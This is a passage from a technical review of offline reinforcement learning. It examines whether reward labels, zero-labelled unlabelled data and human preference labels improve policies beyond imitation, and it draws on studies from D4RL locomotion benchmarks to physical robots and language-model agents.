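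A pessimistic learner can therefore do well if either the rewards are correct or the data are biased in the right direction. But if the data are biased against what the user wants, Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour, and that relabelling the data may not easily fix this. The proof assumes that the data contain every step of the best policy. It applies to ATAC, PSPI and several other methods, but CQL and IQL are not listed among them.

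To estimate the bias of a real dataset, the researchers compare the best possible return $J^*$ with the worst return that a method achieves under the three false rewards:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{reversed}}),\, 0\}}.$$

If we take $J^*$ to be 100, the estimate from ATAC's scores is about 12 for the medium hopper data and 1.7 for the combined medium and expert halfcheetah data. The estimate from CQL's scores on the same hopper data is only 1.6. The estimate therefore depends on the learning method as well as the dataset, and a low value may only mean that the method failed for some other reason.

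### Other changes to the data

CQL's low scores on the walker data have another cause. Before training on false rewards, Li and colleagues removed the transitions in which the hopper or walker fell. When they removed these transitions but kept the true rewards, CQL's score on the medium walker data dropped from 81.4 to 2.1, about the same as with zero rewards. IQL's dropped from 78.4 to 39.3. They suspect that training becomes less stable without markers for the end of an episode. CQL's collapse on the walker is therefore not evidence that it needed true labels. The halfcheetah comparison avoids this problem because there were no falls to remove.

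Removing the falls also gives the learner information about the task, because choosing which transitions to delete requires a judgement about what counts as failure, much as labelling does. The hopper's true reward includes a point for every step it stays upright, so reversed rewards would favour ending the episode by falling. Once the falls are removed, falling takes the policy outside the data, which pessimism discourages. On hopper data from random actions, the removal alone raised ATAC's score from 5.6 to 18.8 with the true rewards.

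The researchers also used the true reward to tune the methods, trying up to four settings for each dataset and each version of the rewards and keeping the one with the best true score. A user with only false labels could not have chosen settings this way.

The same study ran tests on 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, another simulated benchmark. Each dataset contained 110 recordings of a scripted policy, 100 of them with added noise. In the peg-insertion task, cloning succeeded in 58% of tests, while ATAC succeeded in 82% with true rewards, 88% with zero rewards and 92% with reversed rewards. IQL's success rate fell from 60% with true rewards to 11% with reversed rewards.

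These recordings still contained a kind of success label. The original environment runs every episode for 500 steps, but Li and colleagues changed it to end the episode when the robot reached the goal. A pessimistic learner treats such an ending as a state where it can safely stay forever, and a time-out as leading to states the data don't cover. The experiment therefore shows only that ATAC can do without detailed rewards if the data mark which episodes succeeded.

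The researchers also deleted every transition that a safety benchmark had marked as costly and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. ATAC stayed at or below the cost limit on 9 of 16 tasks and PSPI on 6, while the best specialised method for each task did so on 7. The cost labels influenced the policy only by determining which transitions it was trained on.

### Data on which true labels mattered

The replay data allow many ways of staying upright, some much better than others. On the hopper's replay data, cloning scored 26.7, ATAC with zero rewards scored 65.7, and ATAC with true rewards scored 99.4 after falls were removed in the same way. Slightly more than half of the gain over cloning therefore required no true rewards, and the rest came from the labels. On the walker's replay data, the corresponding scores were 19.3, 67.2 and 80.2.

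Labels had a larger effect on the halfcheetah dataset that combines medium and expert behaviour. ATAC scored 91.5 with true rewards and 46.4 with zero rewards, well below cloning. Reversed rewards lowered the scores of ATAC, IQL and CQL to about 40, the level of the medium behaviour alone, so the labels determined which half of the data the policy followed. CQL did well even with zero rewards, scoring slightly higher than with true ones, but with a larger network it scored 88.0 with true rewards and 75.5 with zero.

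Rewards affected CQL most clearly on the halfcheetah data from random actions, where it scored 30.7 with true rewards and 1.0 with zero rewards, compared with 1.9 for cloning. Copying could not have produced the 30.7, because the data contained no good behaviour to copy. ATAC scored 2.2 with every version of the rewards, so on these data it resisted false labels but also learned nothing from true ones. Because the halfcheetah earns a reward at every step, CQL's result shows that labels can move a conservative policy away from imitation, but not that a sparse label can do so when it comes many steps after the actions that led to it.

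### Giving unlabelled data a reward of zero

In practice, labels are more often missing than false. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, simply gave every unlabelled transition the lowest possible reward, set to zero, and trained CQL on all the data. Many of these zeros were false, unlike those in Kumar and Singh's drawer experiment.

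They also tested a version that reweights the unlabelled data. An unlabelled transition gets more weight if its critic value is above the median for labelled transitions, and less if it is below. In each hopper and maze test below, the labelled set contained 10,000 transitions. The last column gives the result of training on the same combined data with all the true labels.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zero labels | Zero labels, reweighted | True labels |
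|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze, expert | D4RL "play" data | 17.2 | 82.7 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| Ant, large maze, expert | D4RL "play" data | 0.7 | 33.1 | 47.1 | 50.2 |
| Hopper, expert | random, 1 million | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Hopper, medium | random, 1 million | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Hopper, random | expert, 1 million | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |
| Hopper, random | expert, 10,000 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 71.9 |

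In the large maze, labelling the unlabelled data with zero reward raised the score from 0.7 to 33.1, and reweighting brought it close to the score with true labels. A learned reward model scored 0 in both mazes, as did two other methods that infer rewards from examples. In the hopper test with medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, zero-reward labels cut the score from 28.7 to 9.9.

The reward model's failure may occur only with very small labelled sets. In a hopper test with expert labelled data and medium unlabelled data, a reward model scored 51.7 and zero labelling 64.4 with 10,000 labelled transitions. With 20,000, they scored 96.7 and 99.2. Yu and colleagues argue that a false zero may do less harm than a false prediction because a zero can only make an action look worse than it is, whereas a reward model sometimes makes an action look better, and the policy then learns to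 choose that action.

### Reward bias and sampling error

To explain when zero labels help, Yu and colleagues derive a lower bound on the return of the learned policy. Let $J$ be the expected return and $\beta$ the behaviour policy of the combined data. Let $d^\beta(s,a)$ and $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the shares of time that $\beta$ and the learned policy spend on each state and action. Finally, let $f(s,a)$ be the fraction of recorded examples of that pair that have labels. With high probability,

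$$J(\pi) \ge J(\beta) - \underbrace{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d^\beta - d^\pi\big)(1-f)\,r}_{\text{reward bias}} - \text{sampling error} + \text{policy improvement}.$$

The reward bias is the error caused by the false zeros. It is large when the learned policy avoids unlabelled actions that were in fact rewarding. The sampling error, as in CQL's lower bound, comes from having too few examples, so adding unlabelled data reduces it. The sampling error grows with the square of the horizon, while the reward bias grows only linearly, so zero labelling is more attractive for long tasks.

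The large maze suits the method in both respects. The task is long and 10,000 transitions cover little of it, so sampling error is high without the extra data. Most of the zero reward labels are also correct, because the ant earns nothing until it reaches the goal. In a version of the mazes with several goals, Yu and colleagues found that data shared from other tasks had a success rate on the target task of only 4.3% in the medium maze and 1.6% in the large one.

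The hopper earns a reward at nearly every step, so most zeros are false. Yu and colleagues suggest that the medium data already covered enough states, leaving little sampling error for the random data to remove. With true labels in place of the zeros, the same random transitions raised the score from 28.7 to 38.9, which indicates how much of the damage came from the zeros. The researchers did not calculate the bound's terms for these datasets, so the bound plausibly explains the two results but did not predict their size.

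If the labelled and unlabelled data have the same distribution, $f$ is constant and the reward bias becomes $(1-f)(J(\beta)-J(\pi))$. This is negative whenever the policy improves on the behaviour policy, so the bound shows no harm from the zeros. In practice the zeros can do harm, because they shrink the average reward while the penalty stays the same. Suppose we add nine unlabelled copies of every episode to the worked example and set their labels to 0. Every average reward falls to a tenth, and the KL-penalised policy with $\lambda = 0.1$ becomes the one that full labels would give with $\lambda = 1$. The probability of *move* falls from 0.960 to 0.195, slightly below its value under cloning. TD3+BC avoids this problem because it adjusts to the scale of the labels. CQL does not adjust, so its penalty may need to be weaker when most labels are missing.

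### Credit propagation or better data to copy

Giving unlabelled data zero reward adds both recorded behaviour to imitate and new paths for value backups, and either could explain a higher score. On the hopper with random labelled data and a million unlabelled expert transitions, imitation is the more likely explanation. About 99% of the combined data came from an expert, so a method that stayed close to the data would have done well with almost any labels. With only 10,000 expert transitions, half of the data were random. Zero labels scored 10.0, compared with 71.9 for true labels, because the learner needed accurate labels to identify which half to follow.

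An experiment on four Meta-World tasks with doors and drawers also points towards imitation, because good behaviour in the unlabelled data mattered more than correct labels. Yu and colleagues shared data between tasks and varied how much of the unlabelled data succeeded at the target task. With 5% successes, nearly all the zero labels were correct, but the learned policies' average success rate was only 21.4%. With 50% and 90% successes, far more zero labels were false, but the average success rate rose to 54.3% and 57.4%.

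The maze results are harder to attribute to imitation, because the recorded ant was usually heading somewhere other than the test goal. The reweighting also depends on the critic. The critic can assign a high value to a zero-reward transition only if value has spread from labelled transitions, either through backups or because the network gives similar states similar values. The rise from 33.1 to 47.1 suggests that these values contained useful information.

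The study did not test whether the expert labels contributed to the score by training the same method on the same combined data with those labels also set to zero. If the score in the large maze stayed near 33, the labels would have contributed nothing. Training only on the labelled data, as the researchers did, changes both the labels and the amount of behaviour available. A behavioural clone trained on the combined data and a one-step critic would also have been informative comparisons.

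The nearest substitute is a comparison with published results for TRAIL, an imitation method that learns a description of actions from the unlabelled data and then clones the expert demonstrations, without using rewards. Yu and colleagues report that reweighted zero labelling did better than TRAIL in the medium maze and slightly worse in the large one. So even the improvement from 0.7 to 47.1 does not establish that backups were necessary. However, TRAIL requires someone to identify which demonstrations came from an expert, which is itself a judgement about quality.

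Li and colleagues trained on false rewards throughout, but not on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data, and they did not test the ant mazes. They also retuned each method for each version of the rewards, so the penalty changed along with the labels.

### Task rewards in older robot recordings

The drawer experiment that Kumar and Singh describe comes from *COG* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2020). Its simulated version has better controls than the maze tests. The older data contained 1.5 million transitions in which a scripted robot opened and closed drawers and moved objects. The robot never touched the object inside the drawer, and it sometimes did unhelpful things, such as placing other objects in front of the drawer. The new data contained 300,000 transitions in which the robot reached into an open drawer, with a reward of 1 for taking the object out.

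Singh and colleagues trained CQL on both collections and compared it with CQL trained without the older data, a policy cloned from all the data, and a policy cloned from hand-picked successful trajectories. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| Starting condition | CQL, new data only | Clone of all data | Clone of chosen successes | CQL, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | 98 | 63 | 82 | 98 |
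| Drawer closed | 0 | 23 | 27 | 68 |
| Open top drawer blocks the handle | 0 | 34 | 35 | 78 |
| Object in front of the drawer | 0 | 22 | 25 | 76 |

The clone trained on all the data saw the same transitions as CQL, so more varied data cannot explain the 45-point gap when the drawer was closed. Cloning only successful trajectories hardly helped, because in no recorded episode did the robot both open the drawer and take the object out. The gap was even larger on a simpler task. The older data showed the robot grasping an object, and the new data showed it placing an object it already held into a tray. When the robot had to do both, CQL succeeded 96% of the time and each clone 2%.

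Length bias is an unlikely explanation, because the task had no terminal states. Credit propagation from the successful grasps is much more likely. The experiment is the strongest evidence in these studies that a reward can change actions in unlabelled states. However, Singh and colleagues did not train CQL with the final reward set to zero, and CQL differs from cloning in more than its use of rewards. They also did not test a one-step critic, which might have passed back some of the credit as well.

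The researchers also tried cloning the older behaviour first and then training the policy with offline reinforcement learning on the new task alone. This policy succeeded 99% of the time with an open drawer but never with a closed one. They believe it forgot the older behaviour during the second stage. In COG, the older recordings stayed in the data throughout training, so backups could continue to pass value into them.

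The rewards in COG were sparse within each episode but numerous overall. On the real robot, the new data contained about 4,000 grasping attempts, which took 34 hours to collect. About half succeeded, giving roughly 2,000 successes to learn from. The experiment does not show how well the method would work if a person had time to label only 20 successes.

### Guarantees for sharing unlabelled data

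Later theory addresses how many labels are enough. Lai, Chang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build on Provable Data Sharing, a method from 2023 that combines a cautious reward model with pessimistic backups. It first fits a reward estimate $\hat r$ to the labelled data. It then labels every transition with

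$$\tilde r(s,a) = \max\{\hat r(s,a) - b(s,a),\, 0\},$$

where the margin $b$ is larger for actions and states unlike those in the labelled data. With high probability, the predicted label is no higher than the true reward, which addresses the tendency of reward models to make some actions look too good. If labels are very scarce or come from a different part of the data, the margin exceeds the estimate and the label becomes 0. Zero labelling is therefore the extreme case of this method.

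Suppose $d$ features are enough to describe the rewards and values. With $N_1$ labelled and $N_2$ unlabelled trajectories of length $H$, the loss relative to the best policy is at most on the order of

$$H\sqrt{\frac{d}{N_1}} + H^{5/2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N_2}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of learning the reward function from few labels, and the second is the cost of learning how actions lead to later states. More unlabelled data reduce only the second term, so beyond some point only new labels can improve the guarantee.

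An earlier bound for learning from labelled data alone is $dH^2/\sqrt{N_1}$. For the same guaranteed loss, sharing unlabelled data reduces the number of labelled trajectories needed by a factor of about $dH^2$, which is 100,000 with 10 features and 100 steps, but it requires about ten times as many unlabelled trajectories as the earlier bound requires labelled ones. These figures come from comparing upper bounds without their constants, so the saving in practice could be much smaller.

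The bound also requires strong assumptions, including a form of Bellman completeness. The data must cover every direction in feature space, whereas the bounds of Kumar, Hong and colleagues require coverage only of the best policy. Lai and colleagues point out that no dataset can meet this condition if the number of features is infinite, as it is for some of the most common kernels. Their more general bound for those kernels depends on how well the data cover the best policy's path, but it does not guarantee a particular rate of improvement with more labels.

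## Studies with labels given by people

In most experiments so far, a program computed the rewards. Labels from people are fewer and less consistent than computed rewards. People find it easier to choose the better of two short clips than to score either one, so many studies collect comparisons and turn them into rewards before offline learning begins.

### From comparisons to rewards

The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choices between pairs. A reward model $\hat r$ predicts a reward for each step, and the model assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total:

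$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1)\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^0,a_t^0)\big) + \exp\big(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1)\big)}$$

Suppose clips 1 and 0 each have five steps, with predicted total rewards of 2 and 1 respectively. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 0.73. If the person prefers clip 1, training raises the predicted reward of every step in clip 1 and lowers that of every step in clip 0, with a strength of 0.27. If the person prefers clip 0, training does the reverse with a strength of 0.73.

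Every step in a clip gets the same correction, so a single comparison does not identify the step that the person liked. The model can learn this only from many overlapping comparisons. Comparisons also do not determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 1 to every predicted reward changes the totals to 7 and 6 but leaves the probability at 0.73. Giving unlabelled steps a reward of zero, as some earlier experiments did, therefore has no clear meaning here.

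A reward model also makes credit propagation harder to detect. If people prefer clips in which a robot is closer to its goal, the model learns to reward progress along the whole route. The policy can then improve far from the goal even if no value has propagated back from the goal.

### Fifteen comparisons in a maze

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) includes a small user study that gives the clearest comparison between human labels and cloning. The task was to move a ball through a simulated maze to a target, but the recordings showed the ball travelling between random places. Six people each compared 100 pairs of clips from these recordings. The method used only 15 of each person's comparisons, chosen because several reward models gave different predictions for them. The trained reward models then labelled every transition,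 and advantage-weighted regression learned the policy.

| Rewards | Score |
|---|---|
| True rewards | 134.6 |
| 15 comparisons from one person, average of six people | 117.3 |
| 15 comparisons chosen from all six people's answers | 122.6 |
| The same constant for every transition | 30.5 |
| Zero for every transition | 34.5 |

The last row also gives the score for behaviour cloning because, as Shin and colleagues point out, advantage-weighted regression with zero rewards is the same as behaviour cloning. Fifteen judgements from one person closed about 83% of the gap in score between behaviour cloning and training on the true rewards. Choosing the 15 comparisons at random worked slightly better for individual users, with an average of 119.8.

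Human labels clearly changed the policy here, but we cannot determine from this study how much of the change came from credit propagation. The learner fits values to the returns that followed in the recording, which makes it a one-step method. The reward model had also scored every position in the maze, so the policy could improve by moving towards nearby positions with higher scores. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require a version that gives rewards only to transitions in the clips people saw. Shin and colleagues did not test filtered cloning either.

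The users also taught the ball to circle an open arena anticlockwise, although no recording contained a complete circle. Judging by the policies' paths, all six users succeeded. This goes beyond copying an episode, but the state includes the ball's velocity as well as its position, so a reward model can learn which direction is good at each place. A policy that moves in that direction at each step will travel in a circle.

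Before the user study, the researchers checked which D4RL datasets need informative rewards. They trained advantage-weighted regression on 17 datasets with true, constant and zero rewards, and uninformative rewards substantially reduced performance on only five. On the halfcheetah replay data, for example, the return was 4,138 with true rewards and 3,830 with zeros. CQL depended on the rewards much more, with a return of 5,603 with true rewards and −512 with zeros on the same data. A good score with human labels therefore means little unless the same learner is also tested on the same data with constant labels.

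### Crowdsourced comparisons

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) present the largest collection of human labels for offline learning. They paid about 100 people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning to compare clips. They gave the workers written criteria and five worked examples, and discarded labels from those who disagreed with experts too often. On a driving task, these steps raised agreement with the experts to 98%.

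Yuan and colleagues then trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to label the whole dataset. They tried a simple network, which scores each step separately, and a transformer, whose scores also depend on the preceding steps. They trained IQL, CQL and TD3+BC with the settings they used for true rewards. The table gives average scores for two of these methods.

| Tasks | Method | True rewards | Crowd labels, simple network | Crowd labels, transformer |
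|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine locomotion datasets | IQL | 81.6 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| Nine locomotion datasets | CQL | 78.3 | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| Six ant-maze datasets | IQL | 57.2 | 55.9 | 56.1 |
| Six ant-maze datasets | CQL | 50.7 | 37.1 | 50.1 |

The study did not compare these results with cloning or constant labels. Kostrikov and colleagues' earlier figures for the same nine locomotion datasets allow a rough comparison with cloning. Their totals work out to averages of 51.9 for plain cloning and 74.0 for cloning the best 10% of the data. IQL with crowd labels did much better than plain cloning but no better than cloning the best 10%. TD3+BC averaged 51.9 with the simple reward model, the same as plain cloning, and 71.8 with the transformer. Selecting the best 10% had the advantage of using true returns, and the two studies used different code. Even so, the locomotion scores are no evidence that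 crowd labels achieved more than a good selection of recorded behaviour would have.

In the ant mazes, IQL did almost as well with crowd labels as with the sparse true reward. Plain cloning is a weaker explanation here because the recorded ant was often not heading for the target. But the workers were instructed to prefer the ant closer to the target and to mark down an ant walking the wrong way, so their comparisons contained information about progress throughout the maze. The score does not show that a judgement made at the goal affected actions at the start, because people had also judged behaviour near the start.

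The driving results show how misleading a comparison with true rewards can be. IQL succeeded in 71% of tests with crowd labels and 70% with a hand-designed reward that combined eight factors. Each dataset contained 800 drives by an agent that succeeded 40% to 80% of the time and 200 by an agent that succeeded at least 95% of the time, so between 51% and 84% of all the recorded drives succeeded. A policy that imitated these drives might have done as well as either version of IQL.

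CQL's results with crowd labels were erratic. On the hopper's replay data, its score fell from 95.1 with true rewards to 1.8 with the simple reward model. On expert data for opening a door with a robot hand, it rose from −0.3 to 102.6. The scale of the rewards is a more plausible cause of this rise than information from people that the true reward lacked. The simple reward model can output only values between −1 and 1, and smaller rewards bring CQL closer to cloning, which works well on expert data.

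The choice of clips matters when labels are few. With only 100 comparisons on the hopper's replay data, IQL scored 42.8 with random clips and 63.3 with clips on which several reward models' predictions differed. With the full set of crowd labels, it scored 87.1.

### How reward-model errors mislead stitching

In *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) show how one error in a reward model can make a policy join the wrong trajectories. The example below follows theirs, but all except one of the reward values are invented.

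The dataset contains four routes, each with two steps:

| Recorded route | True total | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|
| Start 1 → C → good end | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Start 1 → D → bad end | 0 | 0 |
| Start 2 → D → good end | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Start 2 → D → bad end | 1 | 1 |

The only error is in the predicted reward for the step from D to the good end, which is 3 instead of 2. The step from start 1 to D is worth 0. The best route from start 1 goes through C and earns 2.5. But full backups give the route through D a value of 0 + 3 = 3, so the policy takes that route and receives only 2.

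More comparisons between these four routes would not expose the error. The overrated step inflates the third route's score, but that route was already the best of the four, so the model still ranks every pair correctly. The error affects a decision only when backups attach the step to a different beginning. A reward model can therefore match every human label and still be wrong about the routes that stitching creates.

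Conservatism does not prevent this mistake, because every step in the route is in the data. A method that copies whole trajectories according to their predicted return avoids it. From start 1, it can choose only between totals of 2.5 and 0, so it goes through C. Being unable to stitch trajectories together therefore helps protect the method from inaccurate rewards, though it is a weakness when rewards are accurate.

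Tu and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called DTR. Its policy is a Decision Transformer, which copies recorded actions given a desired return. A critic with backups also influences the policy, weakly at first and more strongly as training goes on. The researchers tested DTR with the crowd labels from Yuan and colleagues:

| Method | Backups | Nine locomotion datasets | Six robot-hand datasets |
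|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | yes | 73.3 | 38.1 |
| Decision Transformer | no | 67.5 | 41.3 |
| DTR | yes | 82.9 | 49.1 |

The Decision Transformer is the method in these studies closest to filtered cloning with human labels. It scored 67.5 on locomotion, well above the 51.9 that Kostrikov and colleagues reported for plain cloning. Most of IQL's improvement with crowd labels was therefore achievable without backups, although this again compares scores from different studies. IQL did worse than the Decision Transformer with the robot hand.

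DTR's lead suggests that backups can help if imitation limits their influence at first. When the critic's influence stayed constant, the locomotion score fell to 79.6. The researchers did not trace wrong joins in the trained policies, so the toy example is only a possible explanation for IQL's lower scores. DTR also rescales the predicted rewards, because the reward models gave very similar values to different steps. Without rescaling, DTR scored 80.3.

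### Reward sketching

*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment on physical robots that used a richer kind of label. People watched a video of an episode and drew a curve of the robot's progress towards the goal. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute this way. The researchers collected curves for 894 episodes of lifting a green object, 1,201 of stacking it on a red one and 585 of lifting a cloth. The labelled episodes made up about 2–3% of the recordings, which came from remote control, earlier policies and a script that moved the arm at random.

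People agreed about which moments in an episode were better, but they used the scale differently. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the reward model mainly to rank frames within an episode. If one frame's sketched value was more than 0.2 above another's, the model was trained to predict a reward at least 0.1 higher for that frame. A separate loss term trained it to recognise success. The model then labelled every recording, including those from other tasks.

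The learner used backups but had no conservative penalty or cloning term. It lifted the green object in 80% of trials and stacked it in 60%, over ten trials each. With unfamiliar green objects, the rates were 50% and 40%. It succeeded in 74% of the 50 trials with the cloth.

The most useful experiment kept the reward model fixed and removed some of the recordings. A policy trained on recordings of only the target task almost never succeeded at lifting or stacking. Leaving out only the random movements lowered success with unfamiliar objects from 50% to 20% for lifting and from 40% to 30% for stacking. Imitation cannot easily explain these results, since random movements and other tasks are poor examples to copy.

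The extra data may have provided paths along which credit could propagate. They may also have corrected the critic's estimates for bad actions, a correction that an unpenalised learner needs more than a conservative one. The experiment cannot separate these effects from the reward model's generalisation, because the model had scored every frame for progress. The main results include no comparison with cloning or constant labels.

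The final policies also needed new interaction. Early policies behaved in ways that the reward model wrongly rated highly, so people sketched those episodes and the researchers trained both models again. They repeated this cycle two or three times for each task. In the first round of stacking, the robot picked up the green block and dropped it, and it succeeded only in the third round. All the training used stored data, but that data included the robot's earlier mistakes and people's judgements of them.

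### Success labels and corrections on physical robots

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has since trained a much larger model with human labels. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes this vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. People label each attempt at a task as a success or a failure, and sometimes take control during an attempt to correct a mistake.

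The success label determines the reward for the whole episode. Each step gives a reward of -1, and failure adds a large penalty at the end. A critic learns to predict the total reward from each moment on, so in successful episodes its value is minus the number of steps remaining. It learns from what followed in each recording, without backups. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a critic with backups could in principle do better, but found theirs simple and reliable.

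The method judges an action by comparing the critic's predictions before and after a short stretch of movement. Suppose the critic first predicts that 500 steps remain and, 50 steps later, predicts 470. The robot has used 50 steps to make 30 steps of progress, so the advantage is −50 − 470 + 500 = −20. If the second prediction were 430, the advantage would be +20.

Training adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input, depending on whether the advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. Human corrections are always labelled positive, whatever the critic predicts. The policy learns to copy all the recorded actions, good and bad, given the matching label. When it runs on the robot, its input always includes "Advantage: positive".

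This one-step method stays very close to imitation. A failure can still affect an unlabelled step in another episode, but only if the critic treats the two situations as similar.

The model improved in two stages, and only the first was fully offline. In that stage, it trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations with advantage labels, and then on demonstrations of the target task, all marked positive. Amin and colleagues report that this beat the same fine-tuning without the earlier offline reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the robots attempted the tasks, and the researchers trained the model again on the results. The largest gains came from this second stage, which needed new interaction. The stage more than doubled successes per hour in folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate.

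Corrections are demonstrations as well as labels, so copying them may explain part of the second-stage gain. Two experiments used no corrections. In one, robots folded T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts, and successes per hour rose by 50%. The first round raised the success rate to over 90%, and the second mainly made the robots faster. Much of the 50% gain may have come from the penalty for each step, which can be calculated from a clock without a person.

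The other experiment depended more on the success labels. The robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. Cloning all its own attempts would have preserved the mistake, so the labels must have contributed. Cloning only the successful attempts might also have worked, but the researchers did not report testing this.

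Amin and colleagues compared their method with other ways of using the same data on the T-shirt task. Advantage-weighted regression gave a reasonable success rate but a much slower policy. PPO, a common online algorithm, also did far worse than their method. Amin and colleagues regard advantage weighting as a form of filtered imitation, since data with low weights has little effect on training. The result suggests that the policy can learn from poor actions if those actions are labelled as poor.

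Later work has kept the idea but changed how the policy learns which actions are good. *ALIGN* (2026) predicts the positive or negative condition directly, instead of first estimating an advantage and then applying a threshold. *OVOGO* (2026) moves further from imitation by training a critic on collected robot experience to rank actions, then using the critic to improve new actions that the current policy proposes. The robot does not have to carry out the proposed actions, so this improvement needs no new interaction. *OVOGO* reports better results than the initial robot model on three simulated benchmarks and a physical task with a robot hand. However, this comparison changes the whole training method, so it does not isolate the effect of the labels.

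*RL Token* (2026) uses a simpler source of reward. A person marks the end of each episode as a success or a failure, and every earlier step gets zero reward. Credit propagation should help most with sparse labels like these. But the method learns online, so its results are weak evidence about learning from a fixed dataset.

### Language-model agents

Language models commonly learn from human comparisons through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns which replies people prefer, and the language model trains on new replies it generates. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) notes that value-based methods are not a main component of this training. Success with RLHF is therefore not evidence that a critic can spread human labels through a fixed dataset.

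Offline critics are more relevant to agents that hold a long conversation or carry out a task in several steps. *QLASS* (2025) explains that standard Q-learning is difficult here because the number of possible replies is unlimited, compared with at most 18 actions in an Atari game, and a useful reward may arrive only at the end. *QLASS* therefore starts from a language model already trained on the task, uses supervised learning to train a value network from it, and uses that network to guide the agent's choice of steps.

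*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two ways of training an offline critic for such agents. The Monte Carlo method fits the critic to the rewards that followed each reply in the same conversation. Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL) applies IQL's asymmetric loss and backups to text. Only ILQL can stitch. As with *move* in the worked example, it could learn that an opening that always failed in the data leads to a point where a better reply exists.

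Both methods then increase the probability of replies to which the critic assigns high values. Comparing them on the same human-rated conversations, with the same policy extraction, would nearly isolate the effect of backups.

Much of the recent work instead improves on supervised fine-tuning by selecting or weighting what the model copies. *VLM Q-Learning* (2025) trains agents that take images and text as input. It uses a critic to mask actions that would probably lead to worse results, and fine-tunes on the rest. The paper finds that this can replace ordinary supervised fine-tuning when the data contain poor decisions or badly formatted actions. The method is filtered cloning applied to single actions instead of whole episodes, so it can keep a good action from a failed episode.

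*Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) weights logged conversations by their reward so, as in filtered cloning, a rating of the whole conversation affects every reply in it. But a good question gets a low weight if the conversation later went wrong, and no backup connects it to another conversation in which the same situation turned out well.

Filtering can also be hard to separate from new interaction. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) has a model generate several solutions, keeps those that a reward function or verifier accepts, and fine-tunes the model on them. The paper classes this as offline reinforcement learning because each round trains on a fixed dataset. But when the cycle repeats, the improved model generates the next dataset, so later gains also depend on behaviour that was not in the original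 data.
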